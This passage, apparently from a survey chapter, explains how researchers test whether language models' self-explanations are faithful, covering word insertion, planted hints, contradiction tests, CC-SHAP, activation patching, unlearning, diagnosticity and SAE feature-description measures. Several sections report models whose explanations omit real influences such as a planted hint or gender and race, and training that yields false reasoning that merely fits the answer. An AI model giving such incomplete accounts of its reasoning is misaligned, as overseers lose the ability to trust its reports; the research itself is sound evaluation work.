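The other new measure, F-AUROC, does not depend on k. The evaluator asks the model for explanations at five levels of detail, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plots t against u for each. The score is the area under the outer boundary of these points. It is 0.5 if mentions are unrelated to influence and 1 if the model mentions exactly the influential words. The two kinds of explanation in the table would together score 0.79, regardless of how many insertions changed the answer. A model that ignored the instructions about length and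 always wrote the short kind would score 0.68. F-AUROC therefore measures the range of explanations a model can write, but a user normally sees only one.

Siegel and colleagues applied these measures to 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions in each of three datasets. Larger models were more faithful than smaller ones in the same family. All the measures rose with accuracy on the underlying tasks, and F-AUROC followed accuracy most closely.

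A comparison of instruction-tuned and pretrained models showed why length matters. Instruction-tuned models have learned to follow requests, whereas pretrained models only continue a text and so imitate the example explanations the evaluator supplies. Judged by correlation, the instruction-tuned models were more faithful on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, and the pretrained models were more faithful on e-SNLI. On both datasets, the more faithful group wrote shorter explanations. The plots of t against u suggest that the two groups often had similar ability and differed mainly in how much they wrote.

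### Influences that word insertion misses

The tests insert only single adjectives and adverbs, so they don't measure how a model uses nouns, numbers or whole sentences. Like removal tests, they also miss reasons that duplicate others in the text. For example, adding "superb" to a review that already contains "brilliant" may hardly change the prediction.

The check for mentions is also crude. A program looks for the inserted word or another form of it, so if the word is "superb", an explanation that uses "excellent" instead fails, while one that calls "superb" irrelevant passes. Siegel and colleagues tried having a language model judge the mentions, but early results suggested that this would introduce other errors. Matton and colleagues use a language model's judgement for a related measure in *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which was published outside the ACL venues.

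The choice of tasks is a more serious limit. On common-sense questions, the most sensible reason for an answer is probably also the one that a capable model uses. A model trained to write sensible reasons may score well even if it cannot report its own processing, and this may partly explain why faithfulness rises with model size. Siegel and colleagues warn that scores on such tasks could overestimate faithfulness in cases where a model may conceal an influence, such as a demographic bias. They describe a separate experiment that used pairs of nearly identical cases in hiring, loan approval and university admissions. Across eight models, the explanations left out some influences on the decisions, including gender, race, religion and the formality of an applicant's writing.

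### Planting a hint

Evaluators can also test a larger influence than a single word by adding a hint that favours one option in a multiple-choice question. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the example of a note that, according to a Stanford professor, the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the professor's opinion presumably influenced its answer, and a complete explanation would include that.

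The hint should point to a randomly chosen option, as it does in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026). The score, called hint verbalisation, covers only questions where adding the hint changes the model's answer to the hinted option. It is the share of those questions on which the explanation names the hint as a reason. If hints change 30 of 100 answers to the hinted option and the explanation names the hint in 9 of those 30 cases, the score is 30%. Questions that the model answers with the hinted option even without the hint don't count, because nobody can tell whether the hint played a part.

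A variant called the biasing features test, which Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023, places the bias in the worked examples that precede the question, for instance by making A the right answer in every example. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) combined this test with a measure called CC-SHAP to study quantization, which shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely. They tested six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. On average, faithfulness fell by at most 3.9%, and the larger models held up better. An organisation that quantizes a model to save money therefore probably loses little faithfulness, but Wang and colleagues found larger drops in particular cases and advise checking each use.

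Hint tests detect omissions, which are a weaker fault than false statements. The professor's opinion might prompt a model to recheck its arithmetic and correct a real mistake, and the model might then report only the corrected arithmetic. *A Removal Based Approach* accordingly describes the fault as incompleteness. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, go further and argue that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. How much the omission matters depends largely on the explanation's purpose. Someone auditing a model for undue influence needs to know about the professor, while a student checking the arithmetic may not. In either case, the score covers only one planted influence, not the rest of the explanation.

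### Checking edits that the model proposes

Some self-explanations are counterfactuals, rewritten inputs that the model predicts would change its answer. For example, a classifier might rewrite "The acting is superb" as "The acting is dreadful" and predict that it would label the new version negative. The evaluator then runs the model on the new text and checks whether the label changes.

Wang and colleagues ran this check on several sizes of Qwen2.5. At full precision, the 7-billion-parameter model's edits changed its label in 65% of e-SNLI cases but in only 35% of cases from AG News, where the task is to sort news articles into four topics. The 32-billion-parameter model did no better, at 64% and 31%. The smaller model's edits on AG News were also large, adding, removing or replacing about half as many words as the article contained.

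A failed edit is direct evidence that the model wrongly predicted its own behaviour. A successful edit is weaker evidence of understanding, because a model that replaces most of an article will often change the topic without identifying which words mattered. Success rates are therefore informative only alongside a measure of how much text the model changed.

### Contradicting the explanation

An explanation may cite a fact that isn't in the input. *FaithLM* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, EACL 2026) tests such an explanation by adding a statement that contradicts it to the question. Chuang, Wang and colleagues reason that this statement should shift the model's answer if the explanation contains what the model relied on.

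Their example is the question of whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. The model answers "no", and the explanation is that similar poles push each other away. The evaluator adds the statement that similar poles pull each other closer, and the model now answers "yes". If f(x) is the probability of the original answer and c is the contradicting statement, the contrary-hint score is:

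score = f(x) − f(x with c added)

For the film review, the contradiction might read "The complaint about the plot outweighs the praise for the acting". If that lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.65 to 0.20, the score is 0.45.

An earlier version of the paper, *FaithLM* (2024), describes experiments with two small target models, Vicuna-7B and Phi-2, on common-sense questions, reading comprehension, and questions about cause and effect. GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 wrote the explanations and their opposites. It then tried to improve each explanation, given its earlier attempts and their scores, stopping after 20 rounds or when the target model's answer changed. Scores rose on all three datasets, and the final explanations were closer to human-written ones than those from two simpler methods.

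Two features of this design make the score a weaker measure of faithfulness. First, in the film example, the contradicting sentence strongly implies the answer "negative". A model that accepts any statement in its prompt would change its answer, even if it had originally answered "positive" only because of the word "acting". Chuang and colleagues support the score with a theoretical analysis, but a comparison would be more convincing, such as reversing a sensible explanation that the model is known not to have used. Second, the repeated rewriting makes the problem worse, because the explanation writer receives only the question, the answer and the scores. Over 20 rounds, it could come to favor statements that are most persuasive when reversed. The closer match with human explanations shows plausibility, which this process might produce even without faithfulness.

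The opposites were imperfect. In a check of 100 examples, two automatic classifiers judged at most 86% of them to be real contradictions on one dataset and at most 82% on another. When an opposite doesn't contradict the explanation, a low score gives no information about faithfulness.

Researchers can also edit an explanation that the model has already used. *How (un)faithful are explainable LLM-based NLG metrics?* (Terentowicz, Lango and Dusek, 2025) does this with language models that grade other models' writing. These evaluators mark errors and give an overall score, and readers naturally assume that the errors explain the score. The testbed makes controlled changes to the list of marked errors and measures how the score changes. For example, if an evaluator has marked a wrong date and a clumsy phrase in a summary, removing the date from the list should raise the score, and by more than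 removing the phrase would if the date was the more serious error. Several popular evaluators did not behave consistently in this way.

This tests causal faithfulness. It can show that a grade doesn't depend on the listed errors, which matters to a developer who plans to raise the grade by fixing them. But even if the grade always changes with the list, the list itself could be flawed. The evaluator may have marked the date as an error because the text was in an unfamiliar style, and editing the list afterwards would not reveal that.

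### The self-consistency objection

All the tests so far compare outputs with other outputs. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, ACL 2024) argues that such tests measure self-consistency, meaning whether a model's answers and explanations agree with each other, rather than faithfulness. Two models could give identical answers and explanations while computing them differently.

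The objection weakens a passed test more than a failed one. If adding "greyish" changes the answer, the word influenced the model, whatever happened inside it, and an explanation that omits the word leaves out a real cause. Atanasova and colleagues similarly noted that their own test can show that an explanation is unfaithful but not that it is faithful. A model that passes may have learned what a reasonable explanation looks like for each answer, just as a person can convincingly justify a choice made on impulse.

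Parcalabescu and Frank's measure, CC-SHAP, draws on more information about the model by using the attribution method SHAP. The evaluator scores how much each input word contributed to the answer and how much it contributed to the explanation, then compares the two sets of scores. The result ranges from −1 to +1, and is low if, for example, "superb" contributed most to the answer but "plot" contributed most to the explanation. The evaluator doesn't need to decide whether the explanation mentions a word, so synonyms aren't a problem.

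*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, from the Findings of ACL 2026, compares how much each input word contributes to a model's answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. It reports that Spearman correlation, which compares how the words rank, is a more reliable signal than cosine similarity, which compares the sizes of the scores. For example, suppose the four words of "The acting is superb" contribute 0.04, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.80 to the answer, and 0.10, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.80 to the explanation. Cosine similarity is 0.99, because "superb" dominates both lists, but Spearman correlation is only 0.20, because "the" and "acting" have swapped ranks. The paper also used attribution scores to train models with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour the better of two outputs. This made explanations agree more closely with decisions without lowering accuracy, while ordinary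 training on the same data gave smaller gains.

Neither comparison accounts for the explanation's claim. The explanation "The word 'superb' made no difference" depends on "superb" as heavily as "The word 'superb' settled it" does. CC-SHAP also inherits the faults of SHAP, which works by changing inputs and observing outputs. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore present CC-SHAP as a better measure of self-consistency and don't claim that it settles whether explanations are faithful.

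They also counted the CCT's use of the model's probabilities in its favour. This matters less now because the phi-CCT, a version that uses only the written answers, later gave nearly the same scores. Using probabilities therefore probably does little to turn a test of self-consistency into a test of faithfulness.

### Copying activations between runs

Activation patching examines the model's internal process more directly. A model processes text in successive layers, and each layer has a separate set of activations for each word. Patching copies some of these activations from one run into another to find out which ones affect the output.

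With the film-review classifier, the procedure could go as follows:

1. Run the model on "The acting is superb" and save all its activations. The probability of "positive" is 0.90.
2. Run it on "The acting is dreadful". The probability is 0.10.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the activations for "dreadful" at one layer with those saved for "superb". The probability rises to 0.50.

The replacement restored (0.50 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 50% of the difference, so much of the information that decides the label passes through that point. Repeating step 3 for other words and layers shows where the model processes that information.

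Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria used such maps in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (EMNLP 2025) for a measure called Causal Faithfulness. They make one map for the answer and another for the explanation, and count the explanation as faithful if the two match closely. Among models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, those with additional training to follow instructions and human preferences tended to write more faithful explanations. Siegel and colleagues, using their insertion tests, found no such general advantage for instruction-tuned models.

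Patching addresses part of the self-consistency objection, because two models that behave alike but work differently inside would produce different maps. It also avoids gaps in the text, since both reviews are ordinary sentences. But a match shows only that the answer and the explanation use the same parts of the model, and a false sentence about "superb" may use the same parts as a true one. CC-SHAP has a similar weakness.

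### Making the model forget a reasoning step

Deleting a step from a chain of thought is a weak test of whether the model needed it, because the model may still have the information without that step. For example, a model answering "Can a whale stay under water for a whole day?" might write the step "Whales are mammals and breathe air". It can still answer "no" without that sentence, because it learned about whales in training.

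In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, also from EMNLP 2025, Tutek and colleagues test whether a model relies on the reasoning it writes. They use unlearning, which is brief extra training that makes a model less likely to produce a particular text, to try to erase the information in it. The evaluator has the model unlearn one step of its reasoning and then asks the question again. If the answer changes, the model was relying on what that step stated; otherwise, it may not have used the step.

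Tutek and colleagues tried this with four models on five sets of multiple-choice questions that require several facts. Unlearning a single step often changed the answer. The reasoning the models wrote afterwards also tended to support different answers, which suggests that unlearning changed more than which option the models picked.

The result depends on how well the unlearning works. The extra training can damage the model in general, so an evaluator must check that it still answers unrelated questions as before. Too little training may leave the fact in place, which makes an important step look unimportant. Unlearning also produces a slightly different model from the one being explained. Hsia and colleagues raised the same objection to retraining in removal tests, though unlearning changes the model much less. Finally, a changed answer shows that the model needed the fact, but not that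 it went through the written steps in the order given.

### Random variation, wording and stored knowledge

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that existing perturbation-based tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. Each of their three reasons starts from an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified behind earlier tests. The reasons apply more strongly to some tests than to others.

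The first objection is random variation. A language model usually picks each next word partly by chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers and explanations. A changed answer after an insertion might then have nothing to do with the inserted word. Siegel and colleagues avoid this by always taking the model's most probable next word, as do Wang and colleagues. The *FaithLM* experiments average three repetitions. In hint tests, the evaluator can also count switches to the options that the hint did not favour. If a model moves to the hinted option on 30 of 100 questions and to each of the others on about 4, chance explains only about 4 of the 30. Redwood Research points to a published finding that models switch to the hinted option significantly more often than to the others. The objection is therefore a reason to improve the procedure, although removing chance also means testing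 the model with less variation than users encounter.

Sensitivity to wording is a harder problem. Removing a comma can change an answer, and so can adding "Please answer this question". Perhaps "greyish" changed the answer only because it was an odd word, and any other odd word would have done the same. The insertion tests treat this as a real influence that the explanation should report. It is a real cause, but no ordinary explanation would mention it. Siegel and colleagues reduce the problem by keeping only the 5% of insertions that a language model rated most natural. The hint tests are less affected, because a general disturbance should not favour the hinted option. *FaithLM*'s score has no such protection unless the evaluator also measures the effect of adding an irrelevant sentence. Unlearning is the least affected of these tests because it leaves the question unchanged.

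Asking for an explanation changes the prompt, and Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that this can lower accuracy. The explained answer may therefore differ from the one the model would have given otherwise. None of the tests removes this problem, but an evaluator can measure the effect by asking the same questions with and without the request for an explanation.

The third reason is that models can draw on stored knowledge. They may still predict a review's sentiment after every word expressing it is removed, and they sometimes answer questions that lack the necessary information. This is a problem for tests that delete input words, because an unchanged answer does not necessarily mean the deleted words were unimportant when they were present. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that an unchanged answer can also be evidence against the explanation. If a model's explanation credits the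 word "superb" but the model gives the same answer without it, the explanation is at least doubtful.

Tests that insert text or hints delete nothing, and stored knowledge cannot explain why a model moves towards an option that the evaluator picked at random. However, neither kind of test checks explanations that attribute to the text something the model remembered. *FaithLM* can contradict a remembered fact, but if the model is highly confident in the fact, its answer may not change, in which case an accurate explanation gets a low score. Unlearning is the most direct way to test remembered facts.

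Given these replies, the general verdict of Herrewijnen and colleagues is too broad. Their objections apply most strongly to tests that delete words and to single runs without a comparison. They still consider faithfulness necessary before anyone can safely act on an explanation. The choice of test often depends on access to the model, because patching and unlearning require its internal numbers. For a commercial model that returns only text, an evaluator can use only insertions, hints, contradictions and the model's own proposed edits.

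## Checking the faithfulness tests against cases with a known answer

Suppose the film-review classifier's explanations score 0.7 on one of these faithfulness tests. That score means little unless explanations known to be false would score lower. Otherwise, the test is responding to something other than faithfulness, such as length or fluency. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt the tests, and they also doubt self-explanations because a model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, without separate access to how it reached that answer. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether the explanation or the test is at fault.

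Researchers call a test of a test a meta-evaluation. The difficulty is again that there are no known correct answers to check against, so *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes all existing measures of chain-of-thought faithfulness as proxies.

### Editing a fact to create a known answer

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, an EMNLP paper, try to create an answer key by controlling the model's reason. Their framework, Causal Diagnosticity, has four steps:

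1. Choose a question, such as "Is Rihanna a singer?"
2. Make two versions of the model. Edit one so that Rihanna is a researcher and the other so that she is a lawyer. Both should now answer "no", but for different reasons.
3. Write an explanation to match each version: "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" and "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer".
4. Run the faithfulness test on both explanations with the researcher version of the model. The researcher explanation should get the higher score.

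The result over many such pairs is the test's diagnosticity. If N is the number of pairs, W the number in which the faithful explanation scores higher, and T the number of ties, then:

diagnosticity = (W + 0.5 × T) / N

A test that ranks 150 of 200 pairs correctly, with no ties, has a diagnosticity of 0.75. Random scores would give about 0.5. Each tie counts as half a correct ranking so that a test giving every explanation the same score also gets 0.5. If ties counted as incorrect, that test would get 0 and look worse than guessing.

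Chan and colleagues introduced diagnosticity in 2022 for feature attributions, using random scores as the unfaithful explanations. Random words don't make a usable free-text explanation, so Zaman and Srivastava edit facts instead.

They built four tasks. FactCheck has yes-or-no questions like the one about Rihanna. In Analogy, the model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to" with France or Tonga. One version of the model has Paris as the capital of France, while the other has been edited so that Lyon is the capital and Paris is an ordinary French city. Both should choose France, but only the unedited version can get there by matching capitals. In Object Counting, the model counts, for example, how many of "apple, dog, grape" are fruit. The answer is two whether it counts the apple and the grape or, after an edit, the dog and the grape. Multi-hop Reasoning questions require several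 facts. An example is whether Baldwin has more children than Eastwood, who has seven. The answer is "no" whether the edit gives Baldwin three children or four.

### How the tests scored

Zaman and Srivastava compared six tests on two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Four of the tests damage or reword a chain of thought and measure how the probability of the answer changes. CC-SHAP appears twice in the table because it also works on explanations written after the answer. Each cell gives the diagnosticity for Qwen, then for Gemma.

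| Test | What the evaluator does | FactCheck | Analogy | Object Counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler Tokens | Replaces the reasoning with dots | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Early Answering | Cuts the reasoning short | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Adding Mistakes | Inserts an error | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
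| Paraphrasing | Rewords the reasoning, which should leave the answer unchanged | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | Compares word contributions | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.49 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | Compares word contributions | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.44 / 0.66 |
| Simulatability | Checks whether the explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer | 0.50 / 0.51 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.51 |

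Filler Tokens ranked first overall and was the only test to beat chance significantly on every task with both models. Many of the other results are close to chance. A test can also perform well with one model and poorly with another. On Analogy, CC-SHAP ranked 94% of the pairs correctly with Gemma and 32% with Qwen.

### Why Filler Tokens came first

Zaman and Srivastava suggest that Filler Tokens disturbs the model in a more consistent way than the other tests. Early Answering can cut a text in the middle of a word. In one example, the reasoning that Satchel Paige plays hurling, not baseball, becomes "Satchel Paige profess", and the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.96 to 0.05. The broken text may have caused part of that drop. When they cut at natural breaks instead, the two models' results moved closer together on three of the four tasks. Adding Mistakes and Paraphrasing depend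 on a small helper model, which doesn't always follow instructions. In one example, its "paraphrase" added a sentence stating the final answer.

Another possible reason is the way the score is calculated. A Filler Tokens score is the probability of the answer with the explanation minus its probability with dots in place of the explanation. Suppose the researcher version of the model answers "no" with a probability of 0.97 after the researcher explanation, 0.90 after the lawyer explanation and 0.60 after dots. The scores are 0.37 and 0.30. Because the same 0.60 is subtracted from both, the explanation that makes the model more confident in its answer always scores higher.

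In the standard test, the number of dots varies with the length of the explanation, so the second probability can differ slightly within a pair. Zaman and Srivastava also tried replacing every explanation with the same three characters. For Qwen, diagnosticity on FactCheck rose from 0.83 to 0.95, and it was identical whether the characters were dots, stars, dashes, dollar signs or paragraph marks. This is expected if the filler cancels out.

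The high score therefore shows that a model is more confident after reading an explanation that agrees with its edited fact. That is a reasonable sign of faithfulness when comparing two explanations of the same answer. In ordinary use, however, an evaluator has one explanation per question and compares scores across questions. The probability with dots then varies between questions, so a test that succeeds on matched pairs may not succeed here.

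The same example shows why continuous scores did better than binary ones. A binary version of Filler Tokens records only whether the answer changes. The answer is "no" with either explanation and stays "no" when dots replace the explanation, so both explanations score 0 and the pair is a tie. On FactCheck with Qwen, the binary version had a diagnosticity of 0.50, compared with 0.83 for the continuous one. Continuous scores also did better for Adding Mistakes on all four tasks and for Early Answering on three, but binary scores did better for Paraphrasing on three.

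Simulatability scored 0.50 for a similar reason. Both explanations in a pair support the same answer, so they help the smaller model equally. The test therefore cannot distinguish between two different reasons for the same answer, but it may still work when explanations support different answers.

### Whether the edit guarantees the answer

All these figures depend on the assumption that the edit determined the model's reason for its answer. In the main experiments, the edit is a sentence in the prompt, such as "New Fact: Rihanna is a lawyer". The model's weights don't change, so it still has everything it learned about Rihanna in training. It might ignore the new fact, or answer "no" for some other reason.

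Zaman and Srivastava checked the edits by measuring perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts a text. The faithful explanation should have lower perplexity than the unfaithful one. This was true of nearly all FactCheck pairs but fewer than half of the Analogy pairs, probably because the edits failed to replace well-known facts about capital cities. They therefore call the Analogy results unreliable. If a model still treats Paris as the capital of France after the edit, the explanation labeled unfaithful may be the faithful one, and a low diagnosticity could be due to wrong labels rather than a bad test.

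Zaman and Srivastava then repeated three tasks with MEMIT, a method that edits the model's weights. The edits worked much better on Analogy and Object Counting and much worse on FactCheck. Filler Tokens still ranked first, but only because of Analogy, where it scored 0.77. On Object Counting, its score fell from 0.63 to 0.50 even though the edits had improved. They found no significant difference between the two editing methods outside FactCheck, so the drop on its own is weak evidence, but it is still a poor result for the leading test in a case where the answer key was more trustworthy.

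Another problem is that the researchers wrote most of the explanations to fit the edits. When Qwen wrote its own explanations, Filler Tokens scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on the four tasks, and Paraphrasing scored highest, at up to 0.67. Qwen's explanations often failed to mention the edited fact, at least on Analogy and Object Counting, so it is unclear which explanation in such a pair was faithful. The experiment with researcher-written explanations makes it clearer which one is faithful, but those explanations are less like the ones users see.

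The framework also excludes several widely used tests, because it only works with tests that can score explanations supplied from outside, one at a time. Word-insertion tests require the model to generate a new explanation after each change, which breaks up the prepared pairs. The correlational counterfactual test also produces only one score for a whole dataset. The diagnosticity results therefore neither support nor undermine these tests.

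*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) instead uses experts' labels as the answer key. The experts labelled reasoning by four models in four domains, and the paper compares eleven ways of detecting unfaithful reasoning against those labels. This avoids artificial facts and short, tidy explanations. But as *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* points out, such labels are useful only if people can judge whether a text reflects a model's internal reasoning, which Jacovi and Goldberg deny. Experts can spot a step that contradicts the answer, but not a reason that the model left out. For most purposes, edited facts are the better answer key if the evaluator checks each edit.

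### Training on one test and measuring the others

If several tests measure the same quality, training a model to do well on one should raise its scores on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using a framework called FaithMATE. For each question, a model writes 40 chains of thought. The researchers score them on one test, train the model to write more like the highest-scoring one, and then measure its scores on six tests. In half the experiments, the training also teaches the model to avoid the lowest-scoring chain.

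Four of the six tests damage or reword the reasoning. The other two are CC-SHAP and the share of reasoning steps that change the answer when the model unlearns them. Sun and colleagues used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA (science) and LogiQA (logic).

Training on one of the four damage-or-reword tests raised the scores on the other three in 96 of 144 cases (67%). The clearest conflict was that training on Adding Mistakes lowered the Paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. A likely reason is that Adding Mistakes rewards a model for changing its answer when its reasoning is damaged, whereas Paraphrasing rewards it for keeping its answer when its reasoning is reworded. A faithful model should do both, but training on one test apparently doesn't teach a model to tell a harmful change from a harmless one.

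Training on the same four tests raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases (83%), and training on the unlearning score raised the other five in 47 of 55 cases (85%). Sun and colleagues conclude that the unlearning score is the more dependable training target. The counts give this little support. They exclude one configuration, a Llama model on LogiQA, because its results were exceptionally poor. With it included, the second figure would be 48 of 60 (80%), slightly below the first. The unlearning score is also slow to compute, taking about 20 minutes per question on one A100 processor, compared with 0.04 seconds for Filler Tokens.

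One example of what the training changed is a question about which wheel would stop a car sooner. Before training, a model's reasoning favoured dry brake pads, but the model then chose the option with wet ones. After training, its reasoning was that wet pads grip better because water acts as a bonding agent, and it chose the same option. Its Early Answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The new reasoning is false but fits the answer, and the score doesn't show whether the model used that reasoning to reach it.

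In another case, the model was asked for evidence that fur colour is inherited. Its original reasoning began by saying that parents pass on their fur colour, which made the right option obvious. This reasoning scored 0 on Early Answering because the model could still answer without the rest of the text. The trained model's reasoning went through the options before settling on one, and it scored 0.96. Apparently, an explanation can fail this test just because it begins with its main point.

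The Adding Mistakes test seems to give repetitive reasoning lower scores. Among the examples with the largest gains, eight stood out on this test only. In all eight, training had removed redundant text, and the average length fell from 899 to 730 characters. When reasoning has fewer redundant sentences, a model has fewer ways to recover the answer after an error, so the score can rise even if the model relies on the same reasons as before.

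FaithMATE has no known answers to check the tests against, and Sun and colleagues say they do not claim to verify the tests. Two scores may rise together because the same irrelevant feature raises both. Disagreement is more informative, because when training improves one score and lowers another, at least one of them is not a good measure of overall faithfulness.

### Conflicting verdicts on the same explanation

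*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, August 2026) shows how much the choice of test can matter in practice. The researchers put worked examples with explanations into a model's prompt to raise its accuracy on new questions. To find out whether faithful self-explanations made better examples, they scored the explanations with two published measures of faithfulness.

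One measure averages three checks: whether questions based on the explanation can be answered from it, whether rewriting the explanation to support another option changes the model's answer, and whether the model detects missing important words. The other measure gives a yes or no. The model makes minimal edits to the explanation so that it supports a different option, and the explanation counts as faithful if the model then chooses that option.

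On ECQA, the two measures gave conflicting labels to 48% of the explanations on average, ranging from 36% for Mistral-7B to 54% for Llama-3.3-70B. Across all six datasets, the average was 50%, the same rate as between two coin tosses. This is surprising because both measures include a step in which the model rewrites the explanation to support another answer.

Part of the disagreement comes from the cut-off. The composite measure has no natural cut-off, so Dhaini and colleagues labelled explanations as faithful if they scored at or above the 75th percentile for that model and dataset. If 25% of explanations meet this threshold and 60% pass the yes-or-no measure, at least 35% must receive conflicting labels, however closely the two measures otherwise agree. The 48% therefore applies to this pair of measures with this cut-off, and other pairs may agree more or less often.

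The choice of examples still affected accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Mistral-7B answered 49% of questions correctly with randomly chosen examples, 43% with the examples that the composite measure rated most faithful, and 8% with those chosen by the yes-or-no measure. For Llama-3.3-70B, the examples chosen by either measure raised accuracy by more than 30 points. Dhaini and colleagues recommend treating disagreement between measures as uncertainty and reporting it, which is better than publishing a single score.

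### A check before using a test on a new model or task

Even the best-performing test has to be checked again for each model and task. When Zaman and Srivastava ran further experiments with instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, the diagnosticity of Filler Tokens on Object Counting rose from 0.66 with 7 billion parameters to 0.90 with 72 billion. On Analogy, where the answer key is doubtful, it fell from 0.93 to 0.22.

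An evaluator can adapt their method to the film-review classifier by using an invented word, which avoids conflicts with what the model learned in training:

1. Define the word differently in two prompts. In one, "zorvish" means "brilliantly acted", and in the other it means "beautifully filmed". Ask for the label of "The film is zorvish". Both versions should answer "positive". Prepare about 200 such questions with different words and reviews.
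2. Check that the definition controls the answer. Changing it to "badly acted" should change the label to "negative". Discard any question for which it doesn't.
3. Write two explanations of similar length, one praising the acting and the other the photography. Run the faithfulness test on both explanations with each version of the prompt, so that each explanation is the faithful one once. A test that simply favours the word "acting" will then score 0.5.
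4. Calculate the diagnosticity, counting ties as half. With 200 independent pairs, random scores would fall between 0.43 and 0.57 about 95% of the time, so a result of 0.55 is no evidence that the test works.
5. Repeat the comparison with explanations that the model writes itself, keeping only those that mention the acting or the photography. If the score drops to about 0.5, the test may work only on the evaluator's own tidy sentences, and the evaluator should not use it to grade the explanations that users will read.

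## Testing descriptions of a model's internal features

Concept-based explanations depend on names such as "praise for performances", which can misdescribe the activations they stand for. Researchers therefore test each internal feature's name separately.

A feature here is a part of the model whose activation researchers can read for every word of a text. The simplest kind is a neuron, a single number in one layer. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead, a small extra network that learns to rebuild the model's activations by adding up a few directions from a large set. Each direction is a feature. The SAE's encoder calculates how active each feature is, and its decoder stores the directions.

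### How a language model writes a description

A typical SAE has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (2026). People cannot inspect that many, so a language model describes them. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, used this procedure:

1. Run the model on about 89 million sentences and record the feature's highest activation in each.
2. Keep the 1,000 sentences with the highest activations and pick between 5 and 50 of them.
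3. Mark the words that activated the feature and ask a larger language model for a short phrase that covers them.

The larger model receives only the strongest activations. Parkhamchuk and Payne report in a post on the forum LessWrong that weaker activations make up more than 98% of the total and look much noisier. A description can therefore fit every sentence the larger model received but few of the others.

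### The four FADE measures

FADE, from the Findings of ACL 2025, scores how well a description matches a feature. A description can be broader than the feature it describes. For example, Puri and colleagues found a feature for the expression "under someone's belt" that was described as just "belt".

Clarity measures whether the description is precise enough to produce texts that activate the feature. A language model acting as judge writes texts that fit the description, and the evaluator compares them with ordinary texts chosen at random. Let p be the share of pairs, one written text and one ordinary text, in which the written text activates the feature more strongly. With ties counted as half:

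clarity = |2p − 1|

The judge might respond to a request for 20 texts containing praise by writing 16 that praise meals, hotels and phones and 4 that praise acting. Only the 4 about acting activate the feature, and the other 16 tie with the ordinary texts at zero. So p = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and clarity is 0.2.

Responsiveness uses 500 texts from an existing collection, 50 with the highest activations and 450 from the rest of the activation range. The judge rates each text as expressing the concept clearly, partly or not at all. The evaluator discards the "partly" group and applies the same formula to the other two. In the example, the top 50 texts all praise acting. Of the other 450, 10 praise something else and 440 contain no praise. This gives p = (50 + 10 × 0.5) / 60 = 0.92 and a responsiveness of 0.83. A low score would mean that texts expressing the concept activate the feature no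 more than other texts do.

Purity uses the same ratings to check whether strong activations occur only with the concept. The evaluator ranks the texts by activation and lowers a cut-off step by step. Precision is the share of texts above the cut-off that express the concept, and recall is the share of texts expressing the concept that fall above the cut-off.

purity = the sum, over all cut-offs, of (increase in recall × precision)

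The top 50 texts all contain praise, which gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 50/60. The other 10 texts with praise tie with the 440 without it, so including them means including all 500 texts, which lowers precision to 60/500. Purity is the average of the two precisions, weighted by the recall each step adds: 0.83 × 1 + 0.17 × 0.12 = 0.85. This measure detects features that respond to several unrelated things when the description covers only one of them.

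Faithfulness, as FADE defines it, measures whether changing the feature makes the model write about the concept. The model continues 50 texts while the evaluator multiplies the feature's activation by factors from −50 to 50. The judge then rates the continuations. If R₀ is the share that express the concept when the activation is zero, and R is the highest share at any factor, then:

faithfulness = (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀), or 0 if R is below R₀

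If praise appears in 5 of 50 continuations at a factor of zero and in 30 of 50 at the best factor, the score is (0.6 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.56. A low score means the feature may accompany the concept without making the model produce it. Puri and colleagues note that the score works poorly for features that suppress a concept, and that they did not check whether the altered continuations still made sense.

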